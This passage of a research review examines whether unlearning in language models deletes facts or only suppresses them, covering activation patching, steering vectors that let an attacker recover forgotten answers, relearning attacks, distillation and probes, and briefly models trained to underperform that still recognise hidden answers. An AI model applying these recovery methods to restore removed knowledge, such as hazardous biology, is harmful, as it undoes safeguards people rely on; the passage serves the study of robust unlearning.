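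The experiment by Hong and colleagues is open to this objection. A version of the two-vector network that learned about Ben but never about Ana still has v₁, because it uses v₁ for Ben, but Ana's name gives v₁ a coefficient of zero. Copying in the coefficient of 2 from a network that did learn about Ana changes the scores from (1, 1) to (7, 1). The recovery score is a perfect 1 for a fact the network never learned. So one would expect a score of 0.8 whether training had blocked the fact or erased it. Running the control on real models would be expensive, because it would mean repeating a Llama model's whole original training without any text about Harry Potter.

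The objection also weakens the conclusion about location. The last layers' coefficients depend on all the layers below them. If training had cut a link in layer 10, those coefficients would change too, and restoring them would repair the output just as well. A patch works best where the answer is nearly complete, which need not be where training changed the model. The only part of the 2024 result that still stands is its negative finding that the loss does not come from corrupted value vectors.

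*Suppression or Deletion* includes a control, a classifier that never learned the label "bird", and the test "restores" birds to it too. High scores therefore can't show that the other classifiers had kept the label. Low scores are more informative, at least for methods that leave the later layers working, because those classifiers failed even with the original model's features amplified tenfold.

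Clinicians face a milder version of this problem when they cue a patient with the opening sound of a word, because the cue supplies part of the answer. Patching from a model that contains the fact is closer to saying the whole word and counting the patient's repetition as naming.

Some evidence avoids the problem by using no patch. Kim and colleagues asked several models for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi in June 1975. The correct answer was Hina Ameen, and the never-taught model guessed "Anaya Jehangir". After unlearning with gradient difference, the model answered "Hinaameer Ameen", and after NPO it answered "HinaAmeen". These answers are too close to the correct name to be guesses. Kim and colleagues suggest that such training lowers the probability of the exact tokens in the original answer, so a model that deviates slightly early on can still produce the rest of the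 name. This is strong evidence that the name survived, but it covers only one question, and a model that doesn't make this kind of error may have kept just as much.

### Patching out of the unlearned model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reverse the direction of the patch by putting hidden states from the unlearned model into the full model, which is the model before unlearning. If the unlearned model's lower layers still compute the fact, the full model's upper layers can turn it into the right answer. If those lower layers no longer compute it, the patch replaces the full model's computation with one that lacks the fact, and the right answer becomes less likely.

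Call the resulting fall in the answer's average log-probability d_unl(ℓ), where ℓ is the patched layer. Some fall might occur for reasons unrelated to unlearning, so Lee and colleagues repeat the procedure with hidden states from a never-taught model, which gives d_never(ℓ). The share of the fact erased at a layer is

e(ℓ) = d_unl(ℓ) / d_never(ℓ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

and the Unlearning Depth Score is the average of these shares, weighted by how much each layer matters:

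score = Σ d_never(ℓ) · e(ℓ) / Σ d_never(ℓ)

The sums include only layers where d_never is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's hidden states work as well as the full model's own, and a score of 1 means they work no better than the never-taught model's.

One example is a question whose answer is "historical fiction". The unlearned model had gone through preference training that favored the answer "I don't know". The table shows some of the layers that counted.

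| Layer | Fall with never-taught patch | Fall with unlearned patch | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, the never-taught patch lowers the typical probability of a correct token by a factor of about 3.7, while the unlearned patch lowers it by a factor of only about 1.3. The score over all the counted layers is 0.209, so by this measure about four-fifths of the fact remains.

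A simpler method, the logit lens, gives the opposite result on the same hidden states. It treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one and shows which words that state would make most likely. On this question it gives an erasure score of 0.801. Lee and colleagues attribute the conflict to the lens's fixed matrix, which can no longer decode the hidden states if training rotates them. The full model's upper layers are more flexible and can often still decode them. In the last layer, where no further processing remains, the two methods agree exactly. Kim and colleagues found the logit lens better than two trained alternatives at locating where an answer forms, but they tested it on a model that had not undergone unlearning. The lens may work well on intact models but poorly on altered ones.

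The score passes some sensible checks. Lee and colleagues got scores of 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000 for 1-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. They also compared 30 models trained with the forget set to 30 trained without it. When they took one model at random from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the logit lens and 94.7% for TOFU's truth ratio. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

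They then produced 150 unlearned models with eight methods. These are the scores for the best version of some of the methods, selected using other measures.

| Method | Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.251 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |

All six models score below 0.77, but most are much closer to erasure than to intact storage. If the score is right, training suppressed some of the knowledge in these models and deleted some, rather than doing only one. The preference-trained model in this table scores far higher than the one in the example. The amount of knowledge left can vary widely with the settings of the same method and with the questions asked.

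Ordinary "I don't know" training comes closest to pure suppression. One model trained this way had an average score of 0.076. Questions about people's names, book titles and biographical details all scored below 0.05, but yes-or-no questions scored 0.624. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of denial when the answer is "yes", so training changes something deeper. They suggest that training affects only the output when the answer is a book title, because "I don't know" has no bearing on the title. This explanation is tentative because there were only 21 yes-or-no questions.

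This design largely answers the objection about patches, because the patch now comes from the model under test. But the receiving model is the full model, which contains the facts and might supply them itself. The patch replaces hidden states only where the answer should appear. The full model's hidden states at the author's name remain, and its upper layers can still retrieve the fact from them.

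The never-taught comparison removes part of this difficulty. If the full model can rebuild a fact unaided, it can also do so after a never-taught patch, so d_never is small in layers where rebuilding is easy, and those layers count for little or nothing. But the comparison can't remove the effect of cues that only the unlearned model's states would provide. Because that model descends from the full model, its hidden states may still identify Ana in a form the full model's upper layers can use, even if the link from Ana to her genre has gone. The upper layers could then complete the fact from their own weights. The never-taught model's states would not provide this cue, because that model learned nothing about Ana. A low score could therefore mean that the unlearned model still identifies Ana but no longer stores her genre.

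A high score is also ambiguous, because RMU's meaningless vector would ruin the full model's answer whether or not the fact survived in lower layers. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, capping the score at 1 hides such cases, because a state that does more harm than the never-taught model's state gets the same score as perfect erasure.

A cleaner test would combine the two designs by copying hidden states from an unlearned model into one that was never taught the facts. Any answer the receiving model gained would then have to come from the unlearned model.

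### A correction learned from other authors

The other way round the objection is to use a patch that can't contain the answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* trained models to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers about two of the authors in TOFU. To reverse this, the paper took the model as it was before unlearning and made it unlearn different authors. It ran the model before and after this separate unlearning on English questions about those different authors, and recorded how the hidden states differed. Averaging the difference over the questions and scaling it to length 1 gives a steering vector g for each layer.

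They then ran the first unlearned model on questions about its own two forgotten authors and subtracted the vector as it worked:

h_new = h − α · ‖h‖ · g

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 0.5, the correction is half as long as the hidden state. The researchers applied it to three neighbouring layers in Qwen2.5 and seven in Gemma 2.

g contains nothing about the authors used to test it, because both models that produced it still knew those authors and the questions were about other people. Yet with g, Qwen regained about 50% of what it had lost, and Gemma about 90%. Random vectors of the same length gave only small and erratic gains, so the recovery depended on g's direction.

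The vector came from English questions but also worked in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. One from Chinese questions also worked in all five languages, with Qwen's best scores ranging from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. This fits a block that is largely the same across languages, although earlier results from the same models showed that unlearning in one language often leaves answers in another intact. Perhaps the languages share the block but differ in what triggers it.

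The vector might merely switch off the habit of replying "I don't know", which would reverse only the shallow kind of suppression that refusal training produces. To test this, the researchers tried the method on Gemma models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO, which do not teach that reply. The best scores in English were 56% for gradient ascent and 69% for NPO, and in the other languages they ranged from 42% to 81%.

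These figures are upper limits. The researchers wanted to find the most an attacker could extract, so they chose α and the number of layers using the same facts they were testing. They also picked the layer that worked best. This will have inflated the percentages. The comparison with random vectors is also a little unfair, because in Qwen those had to use the same strength and number of layers.

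Tuning a single push can't have supplied the answers, though. Suppose the researchers could choose among 30 starting layers and 10 strengths. Picking one of those 300 settings conveys about 8 bits, enough to settle eight yes-or-no questions. But there are 40 questions about the two forgotten authors, and most of them require a name (such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti"), a title or a description.

Guessing is a more serious worry, because a model that stops saying "I don't know" will sometimes guess right. The obvious control is to apply the same vector to a model that was never taught the facts, or at least to subtract such a model's score. If the never-taught model scored 10 where the original scored 93 and the steered model scored 50, the residual would be (50 − 10) / (93 − 10) = 0.48. Guessing would have to score far higher than 10 to explain away half of the loss, let alone the 90% in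 Gemma.

### Where the change appears

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* also compares hidden states before and after unlearning, layer by layer. Given the same question, the original and unlearned versions of Qwen had almost identical hidden states through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger gap for Chinese. After that, the similarity dropped sharply. The paper takes this to mean that the model still retrieves the fact and that unlearning interferes with putting it into words.

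Similarity is weak evidence on its own, because in these models even unrelated questions produce hidden states that point in roughly the same direction. The researchers caution that high similarity doesn't show that the model is using the same facts. A small difference could be the part that matters. Their measurements also conflict on whether unlearning leaves the early layers untouched. When they plotted the hidden states for Chinese questions along the two directions of greatest variation, the states before and after unlearning had already separated by layer 10.

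The plots are more useful for comparing the unlearned model with the model before it learned about TOFU's authors. If unlearning had removed the facts cleanly, the hidden states should have returned to where they were then. Instead, unlearning moved them to a new position, about as far from that starting point as the fully taught model's were. This is what one would expect if training added something, but it doesn't show that the facts are still there, since damage would also move the hidden states.

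The researchers split the movement into a part that all questions share and a part specific to each question. The shared part was about the same size at every depth for most languages, while the specific part grew towards the output. A steering vector built from other authors can cancel only the shared part. That may be why Qwen regained only half of its answers, but training could equally have damaged the facts behind the rest.

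### The best case for suppression

The steering result is the best evidence that unlearned facts remain in the model. The vector could not have carried the missing answers and nobody retrained the model, so the answers came from the unlearned model's own weights. The Unlearning Depth Score also suggests that facts remain after some unlearning methods, but the receiving model could have contributed to that result. The two earlier studies show that researchers can make an unlearned model give the answer, but they could also do this with a model that never knew it.

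This evidence is limited to two models, each of which learned invented facts in a late round of fine-tuning and then unlearned just two of 200 authors. The researchers warn that larger forget sets and knowledge from the original training may behave differently. The evidence also doesn't show whether the facts that steering failed to bring back are still in the model.

The nearest clinical parallel is a bilingual patient whose Arabic returns without lessons after a stroke. But the clinician can only wait for the recovery, and has no record of the patient's brain from before the stroke for comparison. There is also no second person with the same brain and upbringing who never learned Arabic, to show how much of a good score comes from guessing.

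Even with all of that, the steering experiment would have no equivalent in patients. It depends on causing the same kind of loss twice in copies of one system, for different facts, and finding a shared component that can be subtracted. Two lesions that destroyed a patient's knowledge of giraffes and of tigers would have no reason to share such a component, and subtracting one from the other would not restore knowledge of either animal. Unlearning two sets of authors produced a shared component because the same training objective had pushed the models' hidden states the same way both times.

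## Relearning after damage and after unlearning

Teaching lost material again is a test that works on people as well as on models. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, relearned them later and measured what he had kept by the effort he saved:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

If someone needed 20 readings to learn a list and 12 to relearn it a month later, the savings are 40%. Savings can reveal memories that other tests miss. Nelson (1978), in *Detecting Small Amounts of Information in Memory*, reported savings for items that people no longer recognised. Similarly, when a patient regains words faster than anyone could learn them from nothing, a clinician concludes that some trace of the words survived.

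The formula doesn't account for practice. People who memorise many lists may get better at it, so a list could take fewer readings the second time even if nothing of it remained. With models, researchers can compare the relearner with a network that never learned the material. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes such a test on speech models that had learned one language and lost it while learning another, as a child adopted abroad might. The researchers counted the training steps each model needed to reach a set accuracy in the lost language. Models that had once known the language needed fewer steps, and the researchers swapped layers between models to find where this advantage lay.

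A surviving trace could be an intact fact behind a block, but it could also be the remains of a damaged one.

### Damaged networks relearn quickly too

Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) corrupted the weights of a small network with noise and retrained it on some of the associations it had learned. The associations they left out also improved. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 random pairs of patterns, then blurred them by teaching it five new pairs without practice on the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten.

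Because the pairs were random, none of them held information about the others, but they did share weights. For example, a network might have three weights, and its output for a fact might be the sum of the weights that fact uses. Fact A uses the first two weights, fact B uses the last two, and both outputs should be 2.

| Stage | Weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
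| After damage | (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| After retraining on A alone | (1.2, 0.8, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.6 |

A is short by 1.2, so training adds 0.6 to each of the two weights that A uses. This raises the shared weight from 0.2 to 0.8, so B recovers 60% of what it lost even though it wasn't trained.

Retraining can also do harm. If the damage had left the weights at (0, 1.2, 0.8), B would still be correct, and retraining on A would push it up to 2.4. But Hinton and Plaut show that the help outweighs the harm on average if the damage is random. In a simple network like this one, the expected benefit to B from a little practice on A, as a share of the benefit from practising B itself, is

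n_AB² / (n_A · n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of weights each fact uses and n_AB is the number they share. Here that is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. It is also about 0.25 for large random patterns that each use half of the weights.

These small benefits add up when a network retrains on, say, 50 of 100 such facts. An unpractised fact improves by a quarter of a unit for each of the 50, or 12.5 units. A practised fact improves by one unit from its own retraining and a quarter from each of the other 49, or 13.25 units. The unpractised facts therefore improve 94% as fast. Hinton and Plaut note that the benefit fades as retraining continues, and that it disappears if the facts don't overlap.

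The ratio doesn't depend on how severe the damage was. Accuracy on an unpractised fact can improve a great deal and still be poor, so a tester needs to check both the improvement and the final accuracy.

### When the damaged store recovers faster than the damaged route

Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, removed connections from a version of Hinton and Shallice's reading network, which satisfies subtractivity. The network had learned to turn 40 written words into their meanings. One pathway led from spelling to a rough meaning, and a "clean-up" loop refined it into the exact meaning. Plaut lesioned either the clean-up loop or the connections just after the spelling input until the network read only about 20% of the words. He then retrained it on half of the words.

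| Connections removed | Passes through the practised words to exceed 90% | Accuracy on unpractised words |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those from clean-up to meaning | Fewer than 20 | Rose from 20% to 68% |
| 30% of those leaving the spelling input | More than 40 | No improvement |

The network recovered quickly when the lesion was among the connections that hold knowledge of meanings, and slowly when it was on the route to them. A clinician who took fast relearning as a sign of blocked access would therefore mistake each lesion for the other.

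Plaut attributes the difference to how consistent the corrections are across words. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a correction for one tends to suit the others. Spelling has no systematic relation to meaning ("cat" and "cot" look alike but mean different things), so near the input a correction for one word doesn't help with others. On this account, relearning speed depends on how much the facts have in common in the damaged part, whether that part stores the knowledge or is a route to it.

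At least one patient recovered in a similar way. Plaut recounts that E.E., a postal worker who had injured his brain in a fall, had trouble getting from written words to their meanings. Coltheart and Byng had him practise half of a set of common words he had misread, using cards with a picture that hinted at each word's meaning. His accuracy rose from 44% to 100% on the practised words and from 44% to 85% on the rest. Spontaneous recovery is an unlikely explanation because his reading was stable before and after the therapy, but he may have learned a better general strategy for reading. Other patients have relearned the words they practised without improving on the words they didn't.

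The choice of practice items also matters. In a longer study with the same title, Plaut (1996) reports that retraining on words atypical of their category helped unpractised words more than retraining on typical ones.

Relearning some associations can help or harm the others, depending on how the network was damaged. Stone and Jupp proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that if the weights drift at random, relearning some associations tends to restore the others in networks that spread each association over many weights. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), they proved that if the weights shrink towards zero instead, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average.

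The three-weight network shows why. Suppose damage halves all its weights, so that A gives 1 instead of 2, and retraining on A then adds 0.5 to the shared weight. If B's correct output is also 2, B moves from 1 to 1.5 and its squared error falls by 0.75. But if B's correct output is −2, B moves from −1 to −0.5 and its squared error rises by 1.25. If the two cases are equally likely, retraining on A raises B's squared error by 0.25 on average. So if unpractised facts don't return, that doesn't prove that nothing was left of them.

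### Three reasons for fast relearning

A model may relearn a fact quickly because the fact is intact but blocked, because part of it survived damage, or because the model has no trace of the fact but is well prepared to learn facts of that kind. Gao and colleagues' never-taught image classifier was an example of the third case. The table shows the results expected in each case.

| State of the model | Practice on the fact itself | Practice on other forgotten facts |
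|---|---|---|
| Intact fact behind a block | Fact returns quickly | Fact returns if the others share the block |
| Partly damaged fact | Fact returns quickly | Fact partly returns if the others share the damaged weights |
| No fact, but readiness to learn it | Model learns it quickly | Answers stay at the level of guessing |

The never-taught reference measures readiness. Suppose a model took 100 training steps to learn some facts and 24 to relearn them after unlearning. The usual formula gives savings of (100 − 24) / 100, or 76%. If the never-taught reference learns the same facts in 30 steps, most of that speedup comes from readiness, and the savings due to a trace are (30 − 24) / 30, or 20%.

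Telling a block from partial damage is harder. The first two rows differ only in how completely the fact returns, and a block that covers some facts more than others could also make the return partial.

### Testing facts that nobody retaught

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer (1948) only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

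I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights, U is the unlearning and I is mutual information. A blocked fact fails this test. So does a model that has learned to avoid "1948" in particular, since its weights still depend on which year is correct.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from behaviour. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 628 of them and test it on the remaining 157. They chose facts that give almost no information about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The model could have learned the 628 facts afresh during retraining, but a score well above guessing on the held-out facts has to come from information that was in the weights before retraining. The steering vector built from other authors relied on the same principle.

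Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used plain text for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the tests. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, after both have had the same retraining. For facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method that kept general performance within 5% of the original.

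That percentage includes lucky guesses. Guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the share of real knowledge recovered would be (70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 83%. The correction is small, and most of the information had clearly survived.

Results differed for random birth years that Deeb and Roger had taught the model. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, those two methods left little that retraining could recover.

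Deeb and Roger suspect that late fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) offers a related explanation for models that take images as well as text. A model can forget fine-tuned facts by going back to the weights it had before the fine-tuning, without losing its other knowledge. It has no such weights to go back to for facts from its original training, and under the paper's assumptions, it must lose something else to forget them. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, models also forgot original knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

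Experiments on fine-tuned facts, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, may therefore make erasure look easier than it would be for facts a model learned in its original training.

Deeb and Roger describe the recovered facts as hidden rather than removed. Their test is strong evidence against removal, but "hidden" suggests that the facts stayed intact. Plaut's lesioned network would pass the same test, because its unpractised words recovered even though he had deleted connections and added nothing to suppress the words. A useful control would damage a copy of Llama with random noise until it scored as low as the unlearned model on the 785 facts, then retrain it in the same way. If the damaged copy recovered just as well, the 88% recovery would not be evidence for suppression over damage.

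The loss was precise, though, which favours suppression over damage. Random noise strong enough to make Llama fail on those facts would presumably harm much else, but these models kept nearly all of their general performance. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model they had built to hide its facts.

Comparing how much models' scores rise during retraining can be misleading when the models start from different levels. If one unlearned model goes from 60% to 75% and another from 30% to 50%, the second gains more but ends with a lower score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where their accuracy on the forget set is almost equal, and uses final accuracy on held-out facts to measure how much knowledge remained.

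A low final score is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, such as a different layer, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test would then miss those facts even though they were all intact.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the model's original accuracy on the forget set. They call it catastrophic if the model has also lost what it was supposed to keep. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

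One experiment tested unlearning on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a forget set of research abstracts and computer code. One version of gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on this set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the size of the weight updates. A single round of retraining on the same set brought accuracy back to about 77%. Xu and colleagues class this loss as reversible and infer that the unlearning had only suppressed the information.

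The evidence for suppression is weaker than in Deeb and Roger's experiment because Yi-6B was retrained on the same material used to test it. A model that had never learned this material might also have improved a good deal with the same retraining. In other experiments, Xu and colleagues retrained on the same amount of retained or unrelated text, and accuracy on the forget set rose more slowly. The gain from unrelated text is more informative because the model could not have learned the answers from it, though the retraining may have repaired general damage.

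Xu and colleagues also gave models up to 100 unlearning requests in a row. Under some settings, performance collapsed on the forget set and on everything else, but retraining restored both. Rewording the prompts or giving the model worked examples did not restore performance. They explain that these methods change the weights little or not at all, so they cannot restore lost representations. But a representation that training has to rebuild sounds more like repairable damage than suppression. A model that fails at everything and recovers with retraining also has much in common with Plaut's lesioned network.

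With harsher settings, the models never recovered. The knowledge may have been gone, or the network may have been too badly damaged to learn anything from brief training. A patient too ill to learn new words would also show no savings in relearning old ones. One could distinguish these explanations by teaching the collapsed model something new and checking whether it learned at a normal rate.

Xu and colleagues found one case of precise forgetting that seemed irreversible. They are right to say only "seemingly", because a different kind of retraining might still have restored the knowledge.

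### Copying the answers into a fresh network

Holding out some facts from retraining doesn't work well for testing abilities such as multiplication, because practising some problems teaches a model to solve the rest. A better test compares how the model relearns the ability with how a network that was never taught it learns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using networks that gave almost the same answers.

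They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. This is called distillation, and the model being copied is called the teacher. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same teacher.

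The outputs of all three models showed equally little knowledge of Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained each model on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the random-start network and the English-only teacher, which learned at about the same slow rate. The result was similar when the task was to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

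So a model could fully meet TOFU's standard, behaving like a model that was never taught, and still differ from it internally. Knowing English can't explain the gap in relearning speed, because all three models knew English. The bilingual model must have kept something from its Korean training. It may have kept the whole ability behind a block, or only parts of it, such as how Korean text divides into words, and we can't tell which from relearning speed.

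Distilling into random weights comes closer to real absence because the new network starts with no knowledge of Korean and learns only what the teacher's outputs convey. Further training changes existing weights only as much as needed to reduce the loss, and blocking the knowledge may be enough. In the example of Ana and Ben, the new network would form v₁ to answer questions about Ben, but nothing would lead it to link Ana to v₁ if the teacher's outputs always treated her genre as unknown.

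Researchers usually can't train an ideal teacher, one that was never taught the ability, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They removed the ability with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, and then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized network. The distilled networks relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 1.3% for the uncertainty method.

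A student model can therefore learn any facts that its teacher's outputs still reveal. If an unlearned model still answered questions about Ana in Hindi script, and the distillation data included such questions, the student could learn the facts from those answers. A teacher that has learned to avoid the correct answer can also reveal it, because an unusually low probability for one genre hints that it is Ana's. The safest teacher would respond as a model never taught the facts would, however the question was asked.

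Training a large model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried randomising the unlearned model only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise

Here α sets how much of the old network is replaced, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and β sets the size of the noise. Distilling the unlearned model's outputs back into the network then repaired it. Replacing more of the network made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance to relearning of a network trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

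In effect, the method adds a deliberate lesion to the unlearning and follows it with therapy on selected material. Hinton and Plaut's result suggests that retraining a lightly damaged network on what it should keep may also move the shared weights back to values that supported what it should forget.

Bruce Lee, the first author, has since become more pessimistic, though he speaks only for himself. He argues that networks do not store abilities in separable pieces, so removing one robustly means rebuilding much of the structure that supported it. If so, there may be no robust method for present-day networks that takes little compute. He thinks robust removal requires heavy damage, but that even heavy damage may leave some of the ability behind.

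The main experiments behind this view used small networks and broad abilities, such as knowledge of Korean. Individual facts may be easier to remove, at least if a model learned them late, as with the birth years that Deeb and Roger added by fine-tuning.

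## Checking the tests on models whose internal state is known

A clinician who decides that a patient has lost a store of knowledge can rarely check, because nobody can look inside the store. With models, researchers can build the right answer in. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes 30 models that learned a set of facts and 30 that did not, and asks which measures of forgetting can tell the two groups apart. Lee and colleagues later ran the same kind of check on 20 measures. But both studies left out the hardest case, a model that is known to hold the facts and doesn't give them. Arsalan Kaleem built such models for *Compared to What?*

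### Three models with known answers

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The models had to forget 48 of the people and retain 60, and no model ever learned about the other 48. Kaleem started with GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million parameters, 28 layers), and made three kinds of model from each.

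- The taught model learned about the forget set and the retain set until it got nearly every city right.
- The never-taught model learned only about the retain set, for the same number of passes. It got 2% to 6% of the forget set right.
- The suppressed model started as the taught model and then went through NPO with a retain loss, but Kaleem froze its lower layers. In one version only the last layer could change, and in another roughly the last quarter of the layers could.

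The frozen layers didn't change, so they produce the same hidden states as they did in the taught model. Any information those states held about a person's city is still there.

This guarantee covers hidden states, not facts. If the taught model looked up the city only in its upper layers, the frozen part might identify the person without containing the city. The logit lens largely rules this out, because it decodes the right city from the frozen layers and shows the answer disappearing only in the trainable ones. The evidence is weakest for the GPT-2 version with three trainable layers. Kaleem notes that in GPT-2 a linear probe can first read the city at about the point where those layers begin, so training may have altered part of the retrieval there.

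The longer a model unlearns, the more it forgets and the more damage it suffers, so a comparison is fair only between models at a similar stage. Kaleem took each model at the first checkpoint where it got at most 15% of the forget set right, kept at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on the retain set, and had a perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 1.2 times the taught model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and this limit allows the average prediction loss to rise by only 0.18.

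Some ordinary unlearning runs did not meet the conditions. Gradient difference failed on both models. RMU succeeded only on Qwen3, and only narrowly, after Kaleem extended its training. NPO succeeded in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, its first attempt failed and Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 1.35, although one of the three new runs would also have met the original limit.

### What the tests can tell apart

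Every test gives each forget-set person a score, and Kaleem uses AUROC, the measure from the autoencoder experiments, to compare a model's scores with the never-taught model's. A result of 0.5 means the test can't tell the models apart, and a higher one means that the model under test tends to score higher. For example, if one model gets 7 of 48 people right and the other gets 2, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (7/48 − 2/48) / 2 = 0.55

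| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, trained wordings | 0.52–0.55 | – | – |
| Correct answers, new wordings | 0.51–0.58 | – | – |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

The first row was bound to come out near 0.5 because Kaleem chose checkpoints where the models got at most 15% right, and with scores that low the AUROC could hardly exceed 0.57. The new wordings are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the checkpoints, but they did little better. Someone who could only ask the models questions would conclude that the suppressed ones had forgotten.

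The other three tests separated the suppressed models from the never-taught one. Kaleem trained each probe on some people and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising names. In the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forget set, then compared the gain on the other half with the gain from training on people the model had never been taught. Two more never-taught GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against the first, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the high values. But Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so that test lacks this check.

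The logit lens works better here than in Lee and colleagues' example, where it made a largely intact fact look erased. This is probably because frozen layers are its easiest case. Their hidden states keep exactly the form that the lens can read in the taught model, whereas ordinary unlearning may change that form.

One measure, used in an unpublished version of Kaleem's study, failed this check. It counted a change as specific to the forget set if the hidden states for people in that set moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for people the model was never taught. Kaleem tried it on LEACE, a procedure that provably removes all linear information about a concept. Afterwards the probes got no cities right in any layer, but the ratio on GPT-2 was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the measure wrongly rejected the removal. It also wrongly accepted one of the suppressed Qwen3 models, which had a ratio of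 1.60 in the last layer. The distance hidden states move is therefore a poor indicator of what they still contain.

### When probes and relearning disagree

Nobody knows the true state of the NPO and RMU models, so this is where the tests are needed. The probes suggest that the cities are gone. After RMU, a probe identifies 10% of them, the same as in the never-taught model. But retraining the RMU model on half of the forget set restores the other half much more than training it on unfamiliar people does.

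The probe gives RMU an AUROC of 0.50 and relearning gives it 0.82. That gap is far too large to be chance, which would typically move an AUROC by about 0.06 with 48 people per model. The evidence that the tests disagree is weaker for NPO on Qwen3, where last-layer probes give 0.57 to 0.62 and relearning gives 0.58 to 0.61. The tests disagree there only on a second scale, where the never-taught model is 0 and the taught model is 1. On that scale, probes in a slightly earlier layer put NPO at 0.01 to 0.11, and relearning puts it at 0.70 to 0.84. Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable for relearning, and RMU's value of 3.2 on it supports that warning. On GPT-2, one of the two NPO runs shows a clearer disagreement, with a relearning score of 0.69.

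The probe result also appears in larger models. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method in which the examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. In a model, the details are the options of a multiple-choice question. Dingeto takes the hidden state h at the end of each option and computes

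w = average of (h_correct − average h_wrong)

over questions the model is known to answer correctly. On a new question, the option whose hidden state points furthest along w is the one the model "recognises". Models that had the knowledge but hid it, because of a prompt or because of training to underperform, mostly still recognised the right option, in up to 93% of cases. In Qwen2.5 7B, unlearning hazardous biology lowered recognition from 85% to 36% with RMU and 38% with NPO. The level for questions the model had never been able to answer was 35%.

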